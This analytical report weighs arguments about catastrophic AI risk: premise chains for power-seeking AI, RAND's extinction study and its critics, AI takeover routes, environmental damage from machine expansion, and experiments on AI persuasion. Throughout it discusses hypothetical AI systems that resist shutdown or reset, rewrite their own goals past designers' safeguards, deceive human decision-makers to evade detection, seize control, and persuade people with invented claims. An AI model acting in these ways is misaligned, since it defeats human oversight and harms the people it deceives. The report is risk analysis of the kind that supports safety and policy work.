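The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even if they had no strong incentive to. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises.

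To test whether the number of premises affected his answer, he wrote a version with only three. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. He admits that he tried to keep his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of six premises, so this is weak evidence. His better reply is that other methods have biases too. Someone who guesses the final probability directly, or uses only two premises, can easily overlook how many separate things have to happen.

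The opposite complaint is that people grant the premises too easily. A single premise can contain several conditions, and a detailed story can feel more convincing even though each added detail makes it less probable. The premise about disempowerment, for example, requires that the AI systems gain enough resources, outdo human organisations as well as individuals, and survive every attempt to correct them, and that nobody can reverse the result later. If each of these four conditions is given a 70% probability, which seems generous, the premise gets 24% instead of 40%, and Carlsmith's total falls to about 3%.

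Yudkowsky could reply that splitting the premise into four steps caused the drop in probability. Settling this requires arguments for each step and for how strongly the steps depend on one another, not just arithmetic. Carlsmith also has doubts, because his scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern.

A single chain also covers only one route to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two routes together instead. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. The other two probabilities, p₃ and p₄, cover two ways in which an AI that has taken over could be unsafe: it might not be well aligned, or people might be unable to correct it. Then:

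p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each of the four probabilities were 50%, the two routes would contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Multiplying all four together, as if disaster required both faults, would give only 6.25%.

Critch and Tsimerman similarly argue that humanity has to avoid all five of their categories of mass killing to survive. If the five were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Carlsmith's estimate therefore can't be taken as the total risk from AI, and he doesn't present it that way. For example, he leaves out misuse and any misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power.

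### The argument that a superintelligence would do nothing

The argument so far assumes that a system keeps its goal. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that a superintelligence designed by humans would sooner or later replace its goal and stop acting.

He starts with a program that solves a sliding puzzle by putting eight numbered tiles in order on a grid of nine squares. The program has a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome. An ordered grid scores 100 minus the number of moves so far, and any other grid scores zero minus the number of moves. In his example the program can solve the puzzle in two moves, for a score of 98.

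If the program can also rewrite the rule, it can choose one that gives every grid an infinite score. No solution to the puzzle can beat this, so the program has nothing left to do. Menezes argues that the same applies to any intelligent system with a utility function. Designers could try to stop the system from changing the function, but a superintelligence would by definition find ways around their safeguards that no human could think of.

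Menezes still thinks superintelligence could be dangerous. A system that is smarter than people but not smart enough to defeat the lock would remain a danger, so a better lock extends the range of dangerous systems. A superintelligence might also start an evolutionary process before it rewrote its own function. Because evolution favours whatever persists, he thinks the resulting systems would put their own survival above everything else.

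The central step also has a problem, because it depends on which rule the program uses to judge the rewrite. Rewriting is a bad move under the original rule, since the tiles stay out of order. It looks good only if the program aims for the highest number it can get, whatever rule produces it. Training might produce either kind of system. Karnofsky notes that his shopping assistant might aim for a good television or for a high satisfaction score from its user.

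A system that aims for a high score could be dangerous too. If its score builds up over time, it has reason to keep its computer running and to prevent anyone from resetting it. Cold Takes makes the general point that avoiding shutdown probably helps with whatever a system is aiming for. Menezes's program lacks this reason only because it reaches an infinite score all at once, after which nothing that happens to the machine can change the score.

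Developers would probably also discard a system that did nothing and train another, so the systems they kept would be the ones that hadn't rewritten their goals. Menezes gives a good reason to doubt that every superintelligence would pursue one goal forever, but his argument doesn't rule out great harm from a system before it stops acting, or from systems that never stop.

### Which harms need which assumptions

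Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for existential risk from an autonomous AI system: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn that this is not a universal checklist, since people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Their outline of a catastrophe that leads to one of the three endpoints has six transitions, while their outline of gradual disempowerment has three.

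Slow damage to culture or politics depends on even fewer assumptions, which makes it easier to support with evidence. Suppose millions of people get their news from a system that developers trained to hold attention, and nobody corrects it for twenty years. Public debate could get much worse even if the system never made a long-term plan, sought power or exceeded human ability. This harm is far less severe than extinction, however, and it would count as one of the endpoints only if a further argument showed that it was permanent.

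In the table, "partly" means that a weaker form of the assumption is enough. For example, a gradual handover requires AI systems that are better and cheaper than the staff they replace, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

| Harm | Capability far above human | Long-term planning | Goals that leave out human welfare | Instrumental convergence | Access to power | Failed human response | Permanence |
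|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by a single AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic |
| Unlimited construction that makes Earth uninhabitable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Permanent disempowerment through a takeover | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment through gradual handover | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
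| Widespread psychological harm | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Slow cultural or political erosion | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |

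## Whether a hostile AI could kill everyone

Extinction caused by a single AI agent requires all seven of these assumptions, and the usual argument for it doesn't explain how people would die. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to fill this gap in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed.

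### How RAND tested the claim

The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. To test this, the team looked for a counterexample in three technologies that people already fear could end the species: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

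RAND's test counted only complete extinction, so an AI that killed seven billion people would have failed it. Much of the public debate is looser. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) points out that only some of the people who quote their "p(doom)", a best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction.

Examining three technologies can refute the hypothesis but not confirm it, because a fourth technology might work. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because hardly any scenario about a machine that doesn't exist yet could be conclusive.

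### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They considered a government that gives AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions, and an AI that gains control without permission. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, Vermeer expects some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland.

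He adds that the explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. But researchers disagree about whether humans could survive such an asteroid, so a smaller disaster might still kill everyone.

Better support comes from *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of what might kill everyone. One team he cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine after smoke dims the sun. Another team predicts less smoke and a milder effect. Even under the worse estimate, about three billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with any other threat.

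The result for pathogens is less clear. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND researchers as saying they could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The main obstacle they see is that communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening, and the AI would still have to reach them.

Experts on engineered pathogens disagree widely too. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. For engineered agents, two researchers he cites consider extinction extremely unlikely but possible, while Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

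Geoengineering was the strongest case the RAND team found against its own hypothesis. Some gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that deliberately releasing enough of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles.

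This route has the best explanation of how everyone would die, but the weakest explanation of AI's role. The authors say it is unclear how an AI would be instrumental. It would have to organise a huge industrial effort and hide both the effort and its effects from people who monitor the atmosphere.

### Why the last survivors matter most

Most of the difficulty in an extinction claim comes from a very small fraction of the population. Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. In a population of 8 billion, one person in 10,000 would survive:

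8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so this disease would leave at least a hundred times as many survivors as needed. The table extends the calculation.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

To get near Vermeer's minimum, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in a million. No known epidemic has come close. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. That matches the first row of the table, but those deaths were limited to two continents.

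The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everybody. If a disease killed everyone it infected but one person in a thousand never caught it, eight million people would survive. That is ten times as many as in Vermeer's example, where the disease was less deadly.

The last survivors are also more likely than other people to live on remote islands, to have had time to prepare, or to have some natural resistance. Others will have changed how they live because they saw what happened to everyone else. These people are harder to kill, so the fact that a disaster has killed 99.99% of humanity is poor evidence that it will kill the rest. To cause extinction, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe has to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn about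 the threat and respond.

This also explains why RAND reached different conclusions about its three routes. Bombs and diseases have to reach people where they are, so living in many different places helps humanity survive them. If the whole planet became too hot, people would have nowhere to go.

Still, 800,000 survivors could be in serious trouble. If they were a random one in 10,000 people, a town of 50,000 would have five of them. They would have no electricity, no food deliveries and perhaps no way to find the survivors in the next town. An untouched island community of 5,000 might have better prospects than the 800,000 scattered survivors. The number of survivors therefore matters less than whether they live in groups that can feed themselves and raise children.

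The RAND report acknowledges part of this problem. It says that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one. It also accepts that an AI might combine several methods, so that one disaster killed people who had escaped another. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise finds combinations more plausible than single causes. He notes that several stresses probably reinforced one another in some past mass extinctions, sometimes over thousands of years. But he still considers human extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together.

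An analyst also has to decide what counts as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count a group that can no longer reproduce as extinct, so an argument that ends with such a group needs further assumptions about biology and technology to show extinction. A forecasting tournament discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

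That paper also uses the tournament's forecasts to calculate the probability of extinction if an engineered pathogen started a pandemic. It was 0.2% for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 3.9% for experts in the subject. Both groups thought that such a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors, but the experts' probability of extinction was about twenty times higher. We can't infer much from these figures about the risk from a superintelligence that directed the pandemic and could act again afterwards.

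### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

The last item is there because the first disaster would probably miss some communities, and the AI would have to keep working after society had collapsed to kill the survivors. AI couldn't keep working in those conditions at present. In the pathogen scenario, the authors expect that the infrastructure it depends on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

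AI may not always depend on human workers. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update could be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Even millions of robots might not be able to replace human workers, since a robot that can carry a parcel can't necessarily repair a power station. But AI would depend less on people with each kind of maintenance that robots learn to do.

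The first item on the list is more doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right given how much planning each would take, but this doesn't show that extinction in general requires an AI that aims for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that remakes Earth's environment for some other purpose, indifferent to whether humans survive, and Bostrom describes a superintelligence that covers the planet with mines and power plants. Neither would need to set out to kill the last survivors, because its construction work would destroy the conditions they live in.

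The RAND team started with a hostile AI, which made the test harsher in one respect because such an AI tries as hard as it can to kill everyone. But they left out the kind of AI that most writers on misalignment worry about, one that kills people as a side effect. Their conclusion about intent therefore depends partly on which scenarios they chose.

They judge that causing human extinction would be extremely hard, but they do not rule it out. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is very uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research.

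### An AI that has already won

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects, among other things, that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three technologies humans already know about. This is a fair point about the scope of the test, but no test could answer it, because there will always be methods nobody has thought of.

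The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, which the Observatory calculates was only about 0.01% of the population. An AI might likewise take control by showing that resistance was pointless, or by manipulating people's beliefs so that they never resisted. Once in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

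If this is right, a slow population decline could be enough to threaten extinction. Suppose that an AI controls the world and the human population shrinks by 1% a year for whatever reason. It would fall from 8 billion to fewer than 5,000 in about 1,400 years. No single year would look like an extinction event, and being scattered across the planet would not protect people. They could reverse the decline at any time in that period if they still controlled their own future, but not if they had lost control permanently.

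In a comment below the reply, its author says that an AI would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans. With that much time, speed would not be a problem, but this does not explain why the AI would want people gone. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect extinction think the AI would sooner or later divert resources that humans need, or do something else incompatible with human life.

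The lack of a deadline gives an AI in control more opportunity to kill everyone, but this argument still needs a reason why it would. If the AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of choosing to do so, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. However, the AI may not make a fresh choice every year. If it had settled goals that allowed people to survive, the chance could be close to zero in every year, however long it ruled.

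RAND's test is also poorly suited to harm that builds up before any takeover. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's proposal that many smaller AI-related harms could gradually weaken society until one critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a single decisive disaster, though she accepts that the idea needs more support. In her scenario, as in the Observatory's, the final event could be much smaller than anything RAND considered sufficient, but hers doesn't require an AI that rules anyone.

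### How control would be lost

A commenter on the Observatory's reply objected that it "moves the goalpost". RAND had deliberately asked about techniques capable of causing extinction, and the commenter wanted the critics to give at least one concrete strategy. The author answered that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, as historical genocides show. That is a good reason to think extinction would be easier after a takeover. But it assumes the takeover, so the argument now depends entirely on explaining how an AI would gain control.

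The Rotterdam example does little to meet that burden. The Germans already had an army in the country, and the Dutch could surrender to recognisable people who had an obvious use for a working economy, so most of them could expect to live. They also got their country back five years later because other countries were still fighting. To make its control permanent, an AI would have to leave nobody outside it who could fight on. The example shows that a population can give in after very few deaths, but not how an AI without an army could get into a position to demand surrender, let alone everywhere.

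The usual arguments for this step lack detail. Truong and colleagues merged six chains of reasoning from four podcast guests into one about why a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. In the merged chain, AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people, a much more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, and so humans can't control the AI or bargain with it. The chain doesn't include any bank account, factory or weapon that the AI would have to obtain, or any point at which someone tries to stop it.

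RAND has since worked on loss of control as a separate subject, but much of that work starts after something has gone wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers how to prepare for an AI that human oversight fails to constrain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what governments could do about a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. Such planning is sensible, but it doesn't require explaining how the AI escaped, and it can't be used to estimate how likely the AI is to win.

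RAND has the stronger case on the narrow question it asked. Anyone who claims that an AI could kill everyone in one sudden disaster has to explain how it would kill the last few hundred thousand people, and RAND shows that two of the most familiar answers, nuclear war and a pandemic, are incomplete. The Observatory has shown that extinction could happen in other ways, and that RAND's result can't support much confidence about the risk as a whole. It hasn't shown that its alternative is likely, and it admits that the scenario is speculative and that no calculation could prove or disprove it.

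The disagreement also matters for policy. Fewer warheads and better pandemic surveillance would help against the disasters RAND studied, but would do much less against an AI that gained power by hiring people, controlling the news and making itself useful. The important safeguards against such an AI are those that keep people able to refuse its instructions and switch it off.

Even an AI that had taken control might prefer to keep people alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy superintelligence that is stronger than humanity and must choose between trading with people and robbing them. If people can flee, robbing them of everything reduces what the AI can take later, so it takes only part of what they make. People can also threaten to produce only what they need to live on. Robbery is then no longer profitable, and a patient AI does better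 by paying for goods in advance.

This incentive lasts only as long as people make something that the AI wants and can't get more easily by itself. It is closely related to the last of RAND's four requirements. While an AI needs people to run its power stations and repair its machines, killing them would endanger the AI and deprive it of their work. If robots could do all of that work, an AI would lose both reasons to keep people alive at about the same time. Analysts can track that change without knowing what a superintelligence would want, by checking which parts of the electricity supply, chip production and machine repair still need human workers.

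## Damage to the natural world

If robots could run power stations and repair machines, an AI could expand its industry without human workers, and that industry might damage the natural world as well as people. On a harm list, the heading "environmental harm" can cover this possibility along with two other claims: that today's data centres use a lot of electricity, water and metal, and that an AI might attack nature on purpose. The three harms have different causes, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

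### The footprint of today's data centres

Only the claim about data centres is based on measurements. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world electricity demand. This was 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030. The agency's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises this to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

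Emissions will probably grow too, because much of the new power will come from fossil fuels. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports an IEA projection that data centres will emit 70% more carbon by 2030, with coal supplying about half the electricity for AI data centres in China and gas supplying about 60% in America. Even so, the IEA expects data centres to produce only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

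AI might also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, several times what data centres will use in 2030. But this saving depends on companies adopting the technology widely, while the data centres are already using power.

None of this requires a misaligned system. A chatbot that does exactly what its developers want uses as much electricity as one that doesn't. The figures help people plan power grids, but they don't show what a superintelligence would do.

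### An AI that harms nature on purpose

In RAND's geoengineering scenario, a hostile AI ruins the climate to kill people, not to harm nature for its own sake. An AI would need a specific goal to destroy nature as an end in itself, and developers have little reason to train an AI to have one. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain such destruction either, because burning down a rainforest doesn't help with most goals, although clearing it might help an AI that wants the land. Unless a person gave the AI such a goal, deliberate destruction is the least well explained of the three claims.

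### How an indifferent AI could crowd out life

The Tech (2026), an MIT student newspaper, reports an example of an indifferent AI given by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a company tells an AI to keep a social media platform's users happy. The AI finds that fake users are easier to satisfy than real ones, creates more and more of them, and finally consumes the Sun for fusion energy to run them.

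The example skips the steps between fake accounts and the Sun, but they are fairly easy to fill in. Each fake user needs some computation, which needs chips and electricity. Once the AI has filled the existing data centres, it has to build more, along with mines for the metals and power stations. These take land from forests and farms, and they release heat and pollution. The AI's goal has no upper limit on the number of happy users, so the damage continues until somebody stops it.

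Most of the argument is about the first step, the goal. *The problem* (2025), an introduction first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, concedes that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but claims that most goals it could have would be very bad for people. The weakness of this claim, as with the podcast guests' version, is that developers don't pick goals at random. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they argue at length that a superintelligence would want something that destroys us as a side effect. But the reviewer thinks they barely argue for another premise, that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. The expansion depends on that premise, because a system that only answers questions has no reason to open a mine.

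The energy a computation uses depends on the chip and program, and better ones can do the same work with less. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) claims that waste heat is "strictly proportional" to the scale and speed of computation, but this holds only for a given chip and program. The IEA finds that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Total consumption still rose, because more people used AI and because tasks such as making videos can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. An AI with an unlimited goal would likewise have reason to use any energy it saved for more computation.

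How fast it could expand is much less clear. Asianet Newsable reports that the potential capacity of 93 purpose-built AI data centres grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. But these centres could draw workers, parts and money from a much larger economy, which would not be possible if the whole economy were growing tenfold. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment already slow the industry. A superintelligence might find ways around these shortages, but anyone who claims this should explain which shortages it could overcome and how.

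Physical damage to the natural world is plausible but hard to measure. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". That is reasonable if they use nearly all the resources, but much less so if they use a tenth. Pollution is an especially vague harm. Machines don't need clean air, so they would have little reason to filter their exhaust, but the damage would depend on what they make and how much of it.

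The last step in the argument is that nobody can impose limits, but at present many people can. The IEA describes communities that oppose new data centres, grids that can't connect them, and investors who might lose interest. For the damage to become planetary, all of these limits would have to fail, along with governments and armies. Claims about mines or heat don't explain how AI would take over, and the same gap weakens the argument about extinction.

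### A worked example: waste heat

Heat is the easiest of these harms to calculate, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, study how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants used more energy every year. They start from the 180,000 TWh that humanity used in 2022, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so:

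2 × 10¹³ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much as waste heat adds. Waste heat therefore has little effect on the global climate today, though it warms some large cities.

To find the warming from a larger amount of waste heat, Balbi and Lingam balance the energy that reaches the surface against the energy that leaves it:

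ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is today's average temperature of 288 kelvin (K), Q is waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 W/m²), and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3). If energy use grows by a fraction a each year, it takes ln(M) / ln(1 + a) years to reach M times its present level.

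The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical machine economy that starts from humanity's present energy use. The multiples and years were calculated for this report and are not Balbi and Lingam's results. Balbi and Lingam model growth of 1% to 3% a year; the 30% rate is an assumption added here to represent very fast expansion. The first row uses the standard estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 W/m² of heating.

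| Waste heat reaches the level that would | Heat (W/m²) | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a doubling of carbon dioxide | 3.9 | about 100 | 156 | 18 |
| Warm Earth by 6 K, perhaps enough for biodiversity to collapse | 20 | about 500 | 210 | 24 |
| Warm Earth by 12 K, leaving large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | about 1,050 | 235 | 27 |
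| Warm Earth by 42 K, when it might begin to lose its oceans | 172 | about 4,300 | 283 | 32 |

Balbi and Lingam warn that their formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Errors in the starting figures make little difference. If the machines produced only a tenth as much heat, growth would cancel the improvement in nine years at 30% a year, or in 78 years at 3%.

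The growth rate matters far more and is the least certain number. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. At 30% it would double every 2.6 years, and the machines would have to build mines, factories and power stations at that pace for decades. The calculation assumes such growth and is not evidence that it would happen.

Data centres are far below these levels. Their 485 TWh a year is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.0001 W/m² when spread over the planet. That would have to grow about 36,000-fold to match the effect of a doubling of carbon dioxide, or about 17,000-fold starting from 1,000 TWh. At 2025's growth rate of 17%, data centres would reach that level in about 67 years, but by then they would be using far more energy than all of humanity does now. These figures count only the electricity, not the heat lost in generating it. Including that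 heat would narrow the gap somewhat but not close it.

Solar power could do less damage through heating but more through the space it takes up. Sunlight warms the ground anyway, so panels add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfectly black and efficient panels, solar energy causes about 30% as much heating as the same energy from fossil or nuclear fuel. To supply 100 times humanity's present energy use, panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover about 6% of Earth's surface, or a fifth of its land if none floated at sea. An AI that chose solar panels could therefore limit the heating for a time but still cover the places where most land animals live.

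The machines might also leave Earth. Balbi and Lingam list expansion into space among the possible futures of a growing civilization, along with collapse and an end to growth. Computers in orbit would not heat the ground, although beaming their power down to Earth would. Soares's AI would have to go into space to consume the Sun, so the example needs a reason for it to ruin Earth first. One possible reason is speed, since Earth's metals and factories are close at hand.

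### Substrate-needs convergence

Writers who draw on the ideas of Forrest Landry make a different argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence and which doesn't depend on the AI seeking more of anything. They claim that a machine economy able to maintain itself would evolve until it made Earth unfit for life, whatever goals its designers gave it.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that an AI that maintains itself without people must replace its worn-out parts, so it also has to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that supply the replacements. Its parts and programs will vary. Those that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply will become more common, as in natural selection. Designers can install checks that remove harmful variants, but any that the checks fail to detect will remain.

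Much of the writer's argument is plausible, and bacteria that survive an antibiotic spread in a similar way. But it doesn't follow that error correction must eventually fail. A checking system could also improve, and copies of a program can be identical in a way that living cells can't.

The next step is weaker. The writer concludes that the machines would push the whole planet towards conditions that kill us, because people need roughly room temperature while factories shape hardware with great heat and pressure. These different needs don't have to conflict. Hardware that works across a wide range of temperatures also works at the temperatures people need, and a chip factory can keep its furnace hot while people work next door. The argument needs a reason why the heat, or some other condition, would have to spread everywhere. Growth could be that reason, as the waste-heat example suggests,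 but then the harm would come from growth rather than from the difference in needs.

Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. The post gives reasons why machines might evolve faster than animals, such as the days or months it takes to make a new part, but no calculation that leads to 500. The figure isn't absurd, since under the formulas above, energy use that grew by just 1.25% a year would warm Earth by 6 K in about 500 years. But the warming would be the same if people used the energy, so it doesn't support the claim about evolution.

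One critic objected that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* replies that this assumes the outcome would be planned, whereas the theory concerns effects that nobody chooses. This is a fair answer to the idea that a wise AI would move away, since even if most machines left, those that stayed could still spread. But it doesn't show that they would spread without limit.

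*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that a barrier between the machines and living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single brief hole would let through a new kind of machine that would consume everything. This assumes that nobody on the living side could find and destroy the intruder. If they could, the barrier would have to be maintained but wouldn't have to be perfect. The overview *Substrate Needs Convergence* goes further and states that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life is impossible in principle. The arguments support a weaker claim, that such an ecosystem might be hard to contain and that it would be reckless to build one without knowing how to contain it.

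### Whether other species count

Substrate-needs convergence is unusual because its endpoint is the loss of all biological life. The three endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki define concern only humanity. A list that uses these endpoints can include the death of the oceans as a cause of human extinction, but does not count it as a harm in itself.

Human and ecological losses don't always go together. If an AI killed everyone with a disease that infected only people, many forests and fish stocks would probably recover. If it covered the continents with factories but kept ten billion people comfortable indoors, with some real say over their future, none of the three endpoints would apply, although most other land animals might be gone. The MIT database's environmental entries don't make up for this omission, since they mainly concern the footprint of today's AI. Experts who rate "environmental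 harm" as a single item may have very different outcomes in mind, from a dry reservoir to the end of life on Earth.

Human history offers the best evidence that indifference can do this kind of damage. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, points out that humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. Hardly anyone set out to displace wild mammals. People wanted food and land, and they were clever enough to take them. The comparison supports the claim that expansion leads to lost habitat, but people also created nature reserves because some of them cared about wild animals, and a truly indifferent AI would have no such reason to limit its expansion.

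Even a reader who cares only about humans has reason to track harm to other species, because it can give early warning of danger to people. In the waste-heat example, biodiversity might collapse at 6 K of warming, while large areas become too hot for people at 12 K. Warming would take about 25 years to rise from the first level to the second at 3% annual growth, but only about three years at 30%.

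## Damage to people's minds

An AI could harm people's minds in at least four ways, even if it left the climate and every ecosystem intact. It might manipulate what people believe, make them so dependent that they lose skills, leave them with nothing that needs doing, or create suffering on a vast scale. Researchers have run experiments on manipulation and dependence. The concern about loss of purpose relies heavily on an analogy with mice, and the concern about vast suffering rests on a philosophical argument.

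### Manipulation of beliefs

An AI's manipulation does lasting damage only if it changes what people believe, the change persists, and people lose the means to correct it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can change beliefs. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than this chat did.

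| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to do research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

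The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An AI indifferent to the truth would therefore lose little persuasiveness by inventing facts.

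The fourth experiment used real money. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### From one opinion to a whole population

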